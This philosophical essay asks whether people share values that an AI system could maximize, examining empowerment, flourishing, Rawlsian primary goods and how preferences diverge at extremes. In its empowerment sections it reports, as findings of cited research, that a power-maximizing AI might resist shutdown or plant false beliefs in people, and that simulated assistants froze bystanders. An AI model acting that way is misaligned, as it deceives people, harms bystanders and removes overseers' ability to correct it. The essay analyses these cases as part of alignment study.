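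People could agree completely on the list and still weight the goods differently. Suppose that only pleasure, knowledge and friendship matter, and that they vary independently and by the same amount. One person gives them weights of 3, 1 and 1, and another gives them 1, 3 and 1. The correlation between the two utility functions is 7/11, or about 0.64, so these people agree fairly well about which outcomes are better. But if the total amount of the three goods is fixed, so that more of one means less of the others, the correlation is −0.5. The two people agreed before because both prefer more of every good, which a fixed total makes impossible. A shared list of goods is therefore much less useful when people have to set priorities than when everyone can gain at once.

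### Values that may have no common scale

All of this assumes that people can always weigh one good against another. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, think they sometimes can't. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good, which they call a preferential gap.

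A small improvement to one option settles a tie but not a gap. If the two countries were exactly tied, a slightly better job offer at home would decide the matter. Suppose instead that she gives the democracy 10 for freedom and 2 for security, and the other country 1 for freedom and 9 for security. She has no exact weights in mind, but any weight on freedom between 0.3 and 0.7 seems reasonable to her, with the rest on security. At 0.3, the other country wins by 6.6 to 4.4. At 0.7, the democracy wins by 7.6 to 3.4. Raising the democracy's security score from 2 to 3 makes staying more attractive at every weight, but at 0.3 the democracy still loses, by 6.6 to 5.1.

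No single utility function can represent the preferences of a person who can't compare some options, because it gives every option a number, and any two numbers can be compared. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem assumes, as one of its axioms, that a person can compare every pair of options. Ruthenis's model makes the same assumption when it adds *u*₁ and *u*₂ to settle a person's inner conflicts. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation. They propose modelling decisions in three stages instead. A person evaluates the options by each value separately, combines these evaluations as far as possible, and then decides, even if some options remain incomparable.

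One could reply that she does have a preference but hasn't worked out what it is. That would be hard to disprove, though people who think for a long time about such choices don't always reach an answer. If the gaps are real, she doesn't have the single utility function that the strong version of the hypothesis requires. A weaker version, that everyone has the same range of reasonable weights and so the same gaps, could still be true. But an AI system that maximized one utility function would have to settle the choices that everyone leaves open.

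In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 frequently cited papers on aligning AI systems with human values. They found that 87% used some form of utility maximization, which puts all values on one scale, while 79% neither defined nor described values. They also tried to classify each paper as monist, holding that a single value explains all the others, or pluralist, but their annotators agreed only 54% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.2. One reason may be that Smart and colleagues associate monism with utility theory, although the two are separate. A person can value love, knowledge and justice for their own sakes and still have a utility function, as long as enough of one could always make up for losing some of another.

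### What people's choices could show

If everybody wanted only happiness, people should choose a happy life over other kinds of good life. A survey could test this by asking people to choose one of three lives: a happy one, a meaningful one, or one full of varied and interesting experiences.

If 60% chose the happy life, 28% the meaningful one and 12% the varied one, two random people would pick the same life 45% of the time, compared with 33% if everyone chose at random. That would be a modest tendency to agree.

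Asking people to choose between a happy life and a meaningful one would exaggerate their differences, since they may want both, and someone who chose meaning might prefer it only slightly. It could also hide differences, since a person who thinks of happiness as Aristotle's "living well" and a person who thinks of it as pleasure would both choose "a happy life".

A survey could ask people to choose between small improvements, such as slightly better health or slightly more freedom, rather than between whole lives, and use their answers to estimate the relative weight of each good. If people wanted freedom only because it leads to happiness, freedom should have little weight once each option also stated how happy the person would be. If freedom still had a high weight, that would suggest people want a list of goods rather than a single feeling.

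Average weights wouldn't show that everyone has the same list, though. If half of a group cared only about freedom and the other half only about security, the averages could look the same as if everyone cared equally about both. A method that gives every good a weight also assumes that people can trade each good against every other, so it can't test whether some values are incommensurable.

### Flourishing as a goal for AI systems

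Ruthenis's second candidate, flourishing, is a common translation of eudaimonia. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) propose flourishing as a goal for AI development. Their group includes researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities. They argue that most alignment research aims to prevent harm, and that AI systems should also help people and ecosystems flourish, much as doctors promote health as well as treat disease.

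The paper describes flourishing as a combination that includes physical and mental health, satisfaction with life, meaning and purpose, good character, and close relationships. The combination can vary with a person's culture, age and circumstances. The paper also discusses four families of theory: hedonism, desire theories, objective list theories, and perfectionism, which holds that a good life exercises human capacities with excellence. It doesn't choose between them, but expresses hope for a virtuous cycle in which good character helps people achieve worthwhile goals, which brings them satisfaction and happiness.

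Such a cycle would support the convergence hypothesis, because people with different theories would then favor the same policies. But the cycle can fail, as it does for the vaccine researcher, who has the character and the achievements without the happiness. Laukkonen and colleagues accept that the parts of flourishing don't reliably occur together, and that people in different cultures and at different stages of life trade them off differently.

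They favour many goals over one. In their view, a system that optimized a single measure such as happiness or productivity could distort the flourishing it was meant to support. They don't assume that people's ideas of the good life, if extrapolated, would arrive at one coherent endpoint, and they say that reasonable communities that disagree don't reliably converge. They therefore want many institutions to oversee AI systems, and users and communities to decide for themselves which conception of flourishing a system should support.

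This is close to a formal account of the good life that each user fills in. It avoids imposing one view, but the system needs other principles for when one person's flourishing interferes with another's. Laukkonen and colleagues suggest starting from values that recur in many cultures, such as safety, relationships, agency and taking part in a moral community. They acknowledge that even these are not universal and that people interpret them differently. Where values are fundamentally opposed, they think designers can't avoid making a normative choice, and they themselves choose to protect liberty and pluralism. Communities that put collective stability or religious authority first may not want an AI system that leaves the good life up to each user.

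## Empowerment as the shared goal

Ruthenis's third candidate, empowerment, seems not to require choosing between conceptions of the good life. An AI system could give people more control over their future and let them decide how to use it. Empowerment also has an exact definition, unlike flourishing.

### Measuring control in bits

In *Empowerment*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) looked for a utility function that would suit every species. They noticed that sugar is good for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person. These seemingly different goals all give the agent more options. Sugar keeps the bacterium alive long enough to reach more places where it can reproduce, status gives the chimpanzee a wider choice of mates, and money gives the person more opportunities. Ruthenis's generalization from pizza and seafood to tasty food is similar but much smaller.

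They define an agent's empowerment as

E = max I(Aₜⁿ; Sₜ₊ₙ), with the maximum over all probability distributions p(aₜⁿ).

The terms have these meanings:

- Aₜⁿ is a sequence of *n* actions that starts at time *t*.
- Sₜ₊ₙ is what the agent's senses register *n* steps later.
- I is mutual information, the average number of bits that the later observation carries about the actions. It is 0 if the agent's actions make no difference to what it observes.
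- The maximum covers every way of choosing the actions, because empowerment measures what the agent could do rather than what it does.

Engineers call this maximum the capacity of a channel. A telephone line, for example, is a channel that carries messages from a speaker to a listener. Here the agent's actions are the message, the world is the channel, and the agent's later senses receive the message. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in an introduction also called *Empowerment*, write that the measure captures how much an agent can "reliably and perceptibly influence the world".

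If the result of every action is certain, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different results the agent can bring about and perceive. Suppose an agent on a large square grid can see which square it is on. At each step it can stay or move one square up, down, left or right, and walls stop it at the edges.

| Position | Squares within one step | Empowerment | Squares within two steps | Empowerment |
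|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the open | 5 | 2.32 bits | 13 | 3.70 bits |
| Against a wall | 4 | 2.00 bits | 9 | 3.17 bits |
| In a corner | 3 | 1.58 bits | 6 | 2.58 bits |

In two steps in the open, an agent can take 25 different sequences of actions but end on only 13 different squares, because going left and then up leads to the same square as going up and then left.

Unreliable actions count for less. Two buttons that each turn on a different light give 1 bit, but only 0.53 bits if the wrong light comes on 10% of the time.

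Empowerment does not depend on whether the agent wants any of the results. A diner who can choose among five dishes he hates has 2.32 bits of empowerment, while a diner who always gets her favourite dish has none. Klyubin and colleagues sum up their principle as "everything else being equal, keep your options open", which would apply to these diners only if they liked their food equally.

### Serving people without knowing their goals

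Jacob Cannell's essay *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* (2022) argues that an AI system could benefit people without a detailed model of their values. The argument has these steps.

1. Whatever people want in the long run, they are more likely to get it if they are alive, healthy, rich, well informed and influential.
2. The further ahead people plan, the more their best plans resemble a plan for gaining power.
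3. An AI system that increases people's power therefore does what their long-term goals require, whatever those goals are.

AI safety researchers call the first step instrumental convergence. They usually treat it as a warning, because an AI system with almost any goal of its own would also have reason to seek power. Cannell accepts the warning but thinks instrumental convergence also makes people easier to serve.

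Cannell gave a more formal version of the second step in the comments. Suppose a person values a future at Σ βᵗV(wₜ), where wₜ is the state of the world at time *t*, V(wₜ) is the value of that state to the person, and β, between 0 and 1, measures patience. He claims that there is a power function P such that, for a wide range of functions V, the plan that maximizes Σ βᵗP(wₜ) is about the same as the plan that maximizes Σ βᵗV(wₜ) as β approaches 1.

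Saving money shows why this could be true. Suppose that savings grow by 10% a year, that one person wants to put on concerts and another wants to build clinics, and that each values a project in proportion to its cost. If they wait a year, they can buy 1.1 times as much, but each values a project a year away at β times what it would be worth to them today. If β is below about 0.91, one puts on concerts and the other builds clinics straight away. If it is higher, both save, and nobody could tell from their bank statements which goal each has. But they have the same reason to save every later year, so without a deadline they never put on a concert or build a clinic.

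A coding assistant provides some practical support for Cannell's argument. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the next piece of code became hard to predict, since that is probably where the programmer has a decision to make. The training used only code that people had already written, without ratings or guesses about their goals. In a study, 18 programmers preferred this assistant to a strong alternative 78% of the time, accepted its suggestions 31% more often, and later deleted 26% less of the code they had accepted. Programmers with very different projects seem to want the same kind of help, at least when it doesn't disadvantage anyone else.

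How far ahead the assistant plans also matters. Cannell describes an experiment by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues in which an AI agent tried to maximize another agent's choices in a simple grid world. The AI opened a door for the other agent and, if it planned far enough ahead, stepped aside to let that agent through a tunnel to a large reward. When it planned less far ahead, it blocked the tunnel, because an agent inside a tunnel has few places to go.

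Counting a person's options is also difficult. You could type a sequence of characters that would give you control of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency, but you don't know which one. Channel capacity still includes that option, so Cannell thinks a practical measure should include only what a person could realistically work out how to do.

### Fun and suffering

Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI safety, objected in the comments that people want to have fun and avoid suffering as ends in themselves. He argued that an AI system whose only goal was to empower people would therefore pursue different things for them than they want for themselves. He developed the objection in *My take on Jacob Cannell’s take on AGI safety* (2022), to which Cannell added replies.

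They differ partly over where human motives come from. Cannell thinks power explains most of them, including curiosity, the desire for status and much of fun, with sex as the main exception. Byrnes distinguished two versions of this idea. People might be born wanting power and discover that fun leads to it, or they might be born wanting fun for its own sake, because ancestors who wanted it tended to gain power and leave descendants. He prefers the second version, since children do things for fun long before they could know it will be useful. Cannell mostly agreed, though he thinks children learn to seek status rather than being born with the desire.

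Byrnes also worries that the AI system would never want people to use their power. He uses T for the things people want for their own sake, such as friendship, beauty and fun, and P for the power to get them. Getting T usually uses up some P, as when the savers finally pay for a concert. A system whose only goal is P would oppose this, and would prefer people who didn't want to use up their P.

Cannell replied that the system could aim to make people as powerful as possible by a certain date. If the date were 2048, its objective would not depend on how they used that power in 2049. Byrnes agreed that this would solve that particular problem. Cannell would also have the system learn what people want in the short term, which is why his title says "almost". These repairs are sensible, but they work by adding information that empowerment alone does not provide about when people want to stop accumulating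 power and what they enjoy.

Another commenter pointed out that people sometimes want fewer options, as when tourists board a submarine or protesters have themselves tied to trees. The commenter cited an experiment in which an AI co-pilot helped people land a simulated spacecraft. When the co-pilot gave too much weight to the pilot's empowerment, it tended to hover, because a craft near the ground has fewer places to go. Cannell answered that the game was too short. He argued that a co-pilot that looked further ahead would land, because a craft that runs out of fuel and crashes has no options. This is a good answer for the spacecraft, but it doesn't explain why people take monastic vows, which are meant to give up some options for life.

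The hardest case in the comments is a person who decides to die after 500 years of climbing mountains and proving theorems. Cannell thinks a fully aligned AI would prevent this, because nearly everyone who wants to die would rather have their suffering removed. But the person in the example doesn't mention suffering, and people today disagree deeply about whether anyone may choose to die.

We can apply Yudkowsky's test for freedom to friendship, which often brings power. Byrnes imagines a system of automatic contracts that manages cooperation better than trust does. People who used it and no longer felt friendship might be more powerful than people are now, but he would still want the feeling to survive.

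Some evidence suggests that people seek out options even when nobody pays them to. In *Empowerment Contributes to Exploration Behaviour in a Creative Video Game* (2023), Franziska Brändle and colleagues analysed the choices of 29,493 players of *Little Alchemy 2*, a game in which players start with four elements and combine them to create up to 720 objects. Players were drawn to objects that would let them create many more, and were not just trying to find combinations that worked. The effect disappeared in a version that hid what the objects were, so players were apparently using their knowledge of the real world to judge which objects would lead to many others.

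This supports Cannell's view that gaining options is part of what makes games fun. But the goal of *Little Alchemy 2* is to create objects, so an object that leads to many others also helps players reach that goal. The study can't show whether players would want options they never expected to use.

### Whether shared means are a shared utility function

Suppose Cannell is right that patient people with different goals begin with the same plan. Upward translation gives some value to means, because it assigns a state in which someone has money the average utility of what is likely to happen next. Agreement about means might therefore seem to amount to the convergence that Ruthenis had in mind.

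A shared desire for power doesn't give people the same utility function, because they assess each other's power by what they expect others to do with it. Suppose Ann campaigns to ban alcohol and Ben campaigns to keep it legal, and each dollar Ann has helps her cause as much as each dollar Ben has hurts it. If Ann has *a* dollars and Ben has *b*, her utility is *a* − *b* and his is *b* − *a*. They agree completely about means, since both want money, allies and good information, but the correlation between their utility functions is −1. Wanting more power for oneself is an agent-relative preference, like the two kings' wish to rule Milan.

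People whose goals don't conflict may still value power differently. An explorer might want as many options as possible, while a villager wants a quiet life that requires only a few. Even if both prefer more power to less, the explorer would take bigger risks to get it, so their utility functions would differ even though they rank levels of power the same way.

Agreement about means still helps an AI system decide what to do first for someone whose goals it doesn't know, and the coding assistant shows that this can work well. It helps much less with deciding what to do once people start to use those means.

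### Primary goods

The philosopher John Rawls also tried to avoid disputes about ends by focusing on means that serve many different ends. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed comparing people's shares of *primary goods*, which he presumed any rational person would want whatever else they wanted. These include rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social conditions for self-respect. A society could then judge whether its institutions were fair without first deciding which way of life was best.

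Thomas Nagel and Adina Schwartz each objected in 1973 that these goods favour some ways of life over others. Nagel argued that they are very useful for plans that individuals can pursue separately, but less useful to someone who thinks a good life requires a certain kind of society, such as one that works together to develop people's higher capacities. Schwartz described a socialist who believes that people realize themselves through their work and that more than a modest amount of wealth hinders this.

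Rawls had already pointed out that nobody has to accept more primary goods than they want. People can therefore turn down money they don't want, but this doesn't help someone who wants to live among people who aren't preoccupied with money.

The same objection applies to empowerment. In a village where every shop closes for a shared day of rest, residents might have five things they can do that day. If one shop opens, they have six, and each resident's empowerment rises by 0.26 bits. Nobody has to shop there, but residents who valued a day on which the whole village rested have lost it, even though their measured empowerment has increased.

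Rawls later based his list on what people need as free and equal citizens, rather than on what all rational people want. This makes the list easier to defend, but it then depends on a moral ideal of citizenship instead of a claim that people's wants converge.

### One person's power at another's expense

Power can also be scarce. On the grid, an agent in a corner has 1.58 bits of empowerment. If a second agent stands still on one of the two neighbouring squares, the first has 1 bit, and a third agent standing still on the other square would leave it with none. Other agents can also increase an agent's options, for instance by sharing what they know. Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv found in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* that the empowerment of two agents in a grid world depended on how much they interacted and how much information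 they shared.

An AI assistant that empowers one person can therefore disempower another. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak et al., 2025) tested this in simulated 5×5 grids that contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each tried to reach goal squares that moved once reached. The researchers trained some assistants to maximize the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. They measured whether the bystander had less control over the next three steps than with an assistant that acted at random. For each type of assistant, the table gives the share of 100 layouts in which this happened.

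| What the assistant can do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two kinds of training had clearly different effects only for the two most capable types of assistant. Assistants that had learned to infer the user's goal and could freeze the bystander froze it repeatedly when it tried to move near the user. Yang and colleagues suspect that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. Assistants trained to empower the user had less reason to freeze the bystander, because they already assumed it would move at random when they estimated the user's empowerment. Empowerment was less harmful to bystanders than the more obvious goal of helping users get what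 they seem to want, but it still harmed them in more than a quarter of layouts.

The assistant caused some of the harm by doing nothing. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner, and the assistant left it there because moving it would not have helped the user. This counted as disempowerment because a random assistant would sometimes move the box. Any loss of control counted, however small, so the percentages measure how often bystanders lost control rather than how much they lost. The bystanders planned by a fixed method, whereas people would learn to avoid or resist such an assistant.

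The researchers also had the assistant maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They compared the results in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. Maximizing the sum increased the bystander's empowerment in 52% of them and made no significant difference in the rest, but users reached significantly fewer goals. Yang and colleagues gave the two people equal weight and noted that nothing in the problem determines the correct weights.

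### Adding up everybody's power

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, propose a goal for AI systems that covers a whole population. They first measure each person's power as

W = log₂ Σ V(g)^ζ, with the sum running over all the goals *g* that the person might have.

V(*g*) is the probability that the person would achieve *g* if they tried, given their limited knowledge and reasoning and other people's likely behavior. ζ is greater than 1, which gives extra weight to reliability. A person who is sure to achieve whichever of eight goals they choose has 3 bits of power. With ζ at 2, a person who can choose between two goals they are sure to achieve has 1 bit, while one who can choose among four goals, each with a 50% chance of success, has 0 bits.

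Using probabilities avoids comparing how much different people enjoy things, and it limits utility monsters because nobody's chance of reaching a goal can exceed 100%. But the result depends on how finely the list of goals divides the world. If the list contains 20 fish dishes and one pizza, someone whose town sells all the fish dishes scores 4.3 bits, and someone whose town sells only pizza scores zero. If the list contains just "fish" and "pizza", both score zero. This is the earlier problem of choosing cells, and a seafood lover and a pizza lover might well choose different cells.

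Because this goal takes account of the limits on people's reasoning, an AI system pursuing it would not offer more options than a person could handle, whereas one that maximized channel capacity would offer as many as possible. It would also ask for confirmation before carrying out an irreversible order. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that the goal also creates undesirable incentives. The system might refuse to be switched off if it thought people needed its help, or give them false beliefs about one another if this increased their total power. In a small simulation, a robot with this goal learned in all five training runs to fetch a key, unlock a door and step out of a person's way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. The simulation included only one person, so it was not a test of how the system would distribute power among people.

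To combine people's power at a given moment, they add up −2^(−ξW) over everyone, where W is a person's power in bits and a higher ξ gives more weight to people with little power. They suggest setting ξ to 1. A person with no power then contributes −1 to the total, a person with 1 bit contributes −0.5, and a person with 10 bits contributes about −0.001. Taking away someone's last choice between two options lowers the total by 0.5. No gain to another person who already has 1 bit can make up for this loss, because it would add less than 0.5.

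The protection doesn't hold against combined gains to several people. If three people have 1 bit each, the total is −1.5. If one of them drops to 0 bits and the other two rise to 10, the total increases to about −1.002, so the system would make this change if it could. Gains to other people who already have 1 bit can outweigh one person's last choice once there are more than 2^ξ − 1 of them. With ξ at 10, that takes more than 1,023 people. To protect each person's last choice against gains to the rest of humanity, ξ would have to be about 33.

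Someone who thinks large benefits to many people can justify a serious loss to one would choose a low value of ξ, while someone who thinks everyone has a right to at least one real choice would want a very high one. Both may want power for themselves, and for the same reasons, but still disagree about ξ.

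## What happens when the shared goal is pursued to the extreme

Two people with slightly different values may agree about almost every choice they face. A powerful AI system could search through far more options than people ever have and choose a world unlike any they have experienced. Small differences in values might then matter a great deal, even between people who had seemed to share a goal.

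### Why the best options differ

Taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best players aren't the tallest people. Similarly, the tennis players with the fastest recorded serves weren't the best players of their time. In *Why the tails come apart* (2014), Gregory Lewis explained why this happens whenever two measures have a strong but imperfect correlation. He showed that the pattern doesn't require a hidden trade-off, though one is a possible cause, for example if very tall players are less agile.

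Suppose wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which vary independently. Someone four standard deviations above average in intelligence is probably about average in conscientiousness, for a total of 4. But far more people are three standard deviations above average in intelligence, and a few of them are also two above average in conscientiousness, for a total of 5. The richest person is therefore probably not the most intelligent.

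The same applies to preferences. Suppose Clara and Dev each score every possible world, each person's scores follow a normal distribution, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of 0.9. An AI system draws a number of worlds at random and picks one. The table gives average results in standard deviations above the mean.

| | 1,000 worlds | A million worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's score for her favourite | 3.24 | 4.86 |
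| Dev's score for Clara's favourite | 2.92 | 4.38 |
| Each person's score for the world with the highest combined score | 3.16 | 4.74 |
| Chance that Clara and Dev have the same favourite | about 37% | about 20% |

Dev would also get 3.24 or 4.86 from his own favourite, so he loses 0.32 standard deviations if Clara chooses from 1,000 worlds and 0.49 if she chooses from a million. As the number of worlds grows, this loss increases and the chance that they share a favourite falls very slowly towards zero. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern, in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, found by simulation that with this correlation the chance is about 50% when there are 70 options.

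Dev still does well, because he gets 90% of Clara's score however long the search goes on. He too benefits when the search covers a million worlds instead of a thousand, and only about six worlds in a million are better for him than one he scores at 4.38. Gwern points out that asking whether one option is the very best on two measures is often the wrong test, since with enough options the answer will be no for any correlation below 1. People would also lose little by compromising. If every pair among 8.1 billion people had a correlation of 0.9, the world with the highest total score out of a million would give the average person about 4.61, or 95% of what they would get from their own favourite.

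Clara and Dev might not feel that they agreed, though. A commenter on Lewis's post noted that two positively correlated measures can be negatively correlated among the cases with the highest combined scores, an effect known as Berkson's paradox. The correlation between Clara's and Dev's scores falls from 0.9 to about 0.12 among the best one in a thousand worlds by combined score, and to about −0.2 among the best one in a million. They would agree to reject all the other worlds but argue about nearly every one on the shortlist.

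### When one person's gain is another's loss

The normal model assumes that the more Clara likes a world, the more Dev likes it on average, no matter how high her score is. This stops being true if raising her score eventually uses up something he needs.

Suppose that Clara cares only about pleasure, and Dev cares about whether people get what they want. The first 10 units of a society's resources go to health, safety and education, and each unit adds a point to both scores. Every further unit goes towards pleasure, which adds a point to Clara's score but takes half a point from Dev's, because people complete fewer of the projects he wants them to complete. If past societies had anything from 0 to 12 units, with every amount equally likely, the correlation between the scores is 0.985. Someone who studied only those societies could conclude that Clara and Dev want practically the same thing.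 But with 40 units, Clara's score is 40 and Dev's is −5, so he would prefer a society with no resources.

The correlation in this example is higher than 0.9, yet the result is much worse for Dev. A correlation measured on ordinary cases doesn't show which model applies to extreme ones.

Alexander (2018), in *The tails coming apart as metaphor for life*, applied Lewis's idea to concepts such as happiness. Scandinavian countries rank happiest when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report how much positive emotion they feel, and African countries when people rate how meaningful their lives are. Everyone can still agree that a rich man with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in constant pain. A child who learns the word "happy" from such clear cases could base it on any of the three measures, so two people could have different concepts of happiness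 for years without noticing. Similarly, Kulveit's image classifier classified ordinary photographs the same way people did.

Alexander thinks moral views have the same problem. A utilitarian, a religious believer and someone who follows strict moral rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But if they could remake the universe, the utilitarian might fill it with rats on heroin, and the believer with people singing God's praises. Alexander doubts that Lewis's model covers this case, because the believer would find the utilitarian's universe abominable, not just second best. He compares moral views to the train lines of the San Francisco Bay Area, which share a track as far as West Oakland and then separate towards opposite sides of the map.

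He feels the same conflict in himself. His moral intuitions formed where the lines run together, so he feels he should follow all of them at once and would be unhappy at the end of any single line. If most people are like this, they may have no settled preferences about extreme worlds, which would leave their utility functions with nothing definite to converge on.

### Whether present agreement would last

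*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, gives reasons to expect that people who agree now would disagree if their shared goal were pursued to the extreme. The essay is mainly about whether people will discover the right moral view and act on it. That is a stronger claim than the convergence hypothesis, because people could all share a goal that was morally wrong. But much of the essay's argument is about whether people's present agreement would last, so it also applies to the hypothesis.

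Its main argument has these steps.

1. People with very different worldviews agree that health, wealth and autonomy are good.
2. These things are useful for many different ends, so the agreement doesn't show that people share the same ends.
3. As technology improves, people will have as much of these useful things as they need, and will turn to what they value for its own sake.
4. Technology will also let them pursue those ends much more precisely.
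5. The changes they want to see in the world will therefore become increasingly different.

In the essay's example, a hedonist and someone who thinks well-being consists in satisfied preferences both want better medicine. But a life designed for as much pleasure as possible might become a uniform state of bliss, with hardly any preferences left to satisfy. Someone who valued satisfied preferences could think that each further step toward that state made the life worse, as Dev does once the first 10 units are spent.

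One can think of each view as a list of improvements in order of priority. Both lists might begin with curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, and match for many items after that. Eventually they could diverge to the point where the best future under one view rules out the best future under the other.

Some of today's agreement may also come from pressure to conform. The essay cites the Mormon Church, which endorsed polygamy until the United States government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. Such agreement might not last if the pressure were removed.

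Even people who accept the same theory could disagree about how to carry it out. Two utilitarians who want as much pleasure as possible would have to agree on what pleasure is, which experiences are best, and which kinds of brain or computer produce them most efficiently. Forethought says that relying on shared human preferences to produce this agreement is like expecting two people to pick the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

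Steps 1 and 2 are convincing, and they match the earlier conclusion that a shared desire for power doesn't give people a shared utility function. Step 5 is less certain. People may also value some useful things for their own sake, as Frankena's list suggests for health and freedom, and they would still agree about those in extreme cases. They could also want different ends that are easy to achieve together. The argument shows that present agreement is weak evidence about extreme cases, but it doesn't show that people will disagree about them.

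### How far compromise could replace convergence

Forethought considers compromise a more likely route to a very good future than widespread agreement. Suppose most people want a pleasant world much like today's without its problems, while a minority wants as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy. Each side would get nearly everything it wants, even though their goals are very different.

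This works because the majority's goal takes few resources to satisfy. Bargaining is harder between people whose goals are *linear* in resources, meaning that twice the resources are always worth twice as much to them. Suppose two such groups have 100 units of resources between them. An equal split gives each group 50 units to spend on its own ideal. They could instead spend all 100 on a single society that partly realizes both ideals, such as one whose members are both blissful and wise. If each unit spent on this society is worth 90% as much to each group as a unit spent on its own ideal, each group gets the equivalent of 90 units. Both groups prefer the shared society to the split only if that figure is above 50%, which is unlikely, according to the essay, when each ideal is very specific.

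Having similar values can even make a bargain harder. Suppose two people care mostly about worship but believe in different gods, and a third cares mostly about the environment. According to the essay, either believer could probably gain more from a deal with the environmentalist than from one with the other believer, because no act of worship serves both gods. This is awkward for the convergence hypothesis, which treats agreement on an abstract variable, such as the importance of worship, as good news.

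Threats are another danger. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat large numbers of them unless an animal lover hands over resources. The animal lover is worse off for having met this person, whether or not they give in. Carrying out even a few such threats could destroy much of the future's value, according to views that give bad things more weight than good ones. Compromise could also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because a majority bans things it doesn't care about but a minority values highly.

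If people could prevent such threats, Forethought expects that compromise would fall well short mainly when judged by linear moral views. MacAskill, partly because of the arguments for compromise, has raised his estimate of the future's expected value if humanity survives from less than 1% of what it could be to between 5% and 10%.

### The shared goal as a floor

Ruthenis was more optimistic about maximizing a shared goal. Since many different worlds would satisfy the goal equally well, he expected a system pursuing it to leave people alone unless events were heading towards something nightmarish. He called this a "safety net" that limits how bad things can get.

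A large number of acceptable worlds doesn't guarantee this. A paperclip maximizer also accepts an enormous number of worlds, but none of them contains people. It depends on whether the best cell contains worlds that nearly everyone could accept, and whether people can choose among them.

If it does, a floor requires much less agreement than a search for the best world. Suppose the AI system treats all worlds that Clara scores at 2 or more as equally good and picks one at random. In the normal model, Dev's average score is 2.1, and his chance of getting a world he considers below average is about four in a million. In the model with limited resources, Dev's score is also 10 if the system stops when Clara's score reaches 10, but −5 if it spends all 40 units.

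But people also have to agree on where the floor should be. If the system stops only when Clara's score reaches 20, Dev's falls to 5, and if it stops at 30, Dev's falls to 0. Someone with a linear goal may not want the system to stop at all, because every galaxy left alone is a loss to them. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, an online question-and-answer session about the essays, Moorhouse said that a future could achieve only a tiny fraction of what was possible and still be wildly better than the world today, with real joy and freedom. A floor could therefore be an enormous success for most people even if it was a failure by the standards of someone who wanted the best possible universe.

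A system that maximizes expected utility might keep intervening even after the world was good enough, because it could always make a disaster slightly less likely. It might watch people very closely to raise the chance of the world staying good enough from 99.9% to 99.99%. To prevent this, the shared goal would have to count such close supervision as a serious loss. A commenter on Ruthenis's post raised a related worry, that people may want their own actions to matter, and suggested that the system should look for the best action for an AI to take rather than the best world, even if that meant shutting itself down because people preferred to deal with their own problems.

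Ruthenis is right if most people's utility rises steeply until life is good and then levels off, if they roughly agree on where it levels off, and if the goal leaves the remaining choices to them. His case is strongest when the alternative is a catastrophe that nearly everyone would rank last. Forethought's pessimism about convergence is justified if utility keeps rising with resources, if the system is powerful enough to pursue a very specific ideal, and if one person's ideal uses up resources that another's requires. The same person's utility could level off for some things and keep rising for others. They might want only enough food and safety for themselves but as many shrines to their god as the universe can hold.

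## Do people agree more on abstract values than on concrete cases?

If the convergence hypothesis is true, people should agree more about general values than about particular choices. The most direct test would be to ask the same people about both and compare how far their agreement exceeds chance at each level. International surveys of values cover only general values, but they are the best-known evidence that people everywhere want much the same things.

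### Ten values in a similar order

Many of these surveys use the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's 1992 theory, which sorts values into ten types. The European Social Survey (2023), a regular survey of attitudes across Europe, based its values questionnaire on the theory because the ten types are "probably comprehensive" in covering the main orientations that different cultures recognize. Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as someone who thinks everybody in the world should have equal opportunities, and rate how much each person is like them.

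Elster, Bardi and colleagues (2026), in *On being better than average in values*, gave a questionnaire of this kind to 993 adults in the United States, China and Malaysia. The table shows the participants' average ratings on a scale from 1 to 6. The definitions are shortened from Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*.

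| Value | What it covers | United States | China | Malaysia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | 5.06 | 4.52 | 4.81 |
| Self-direction | Thinking and acting independently | 4.96 | 4.64 | 4.52 |
| Security | Safety and stability for oneself and society | 4.93 | 4.76 | 4.95 |
| Universalism | The welfare of all people and of nature | 4.66 | 4.41 | 4.52 |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | 4.55 | 4.34 | 4.21 |
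| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | 4.37 | 4.03 | 4.45 |
| Conformity | Not upsetting others or breaking social norms | 4.34 | 4.34 | 4.71 |
| Achievement | Success by society's standards | 4.23 | 4.07 | 4.58 |
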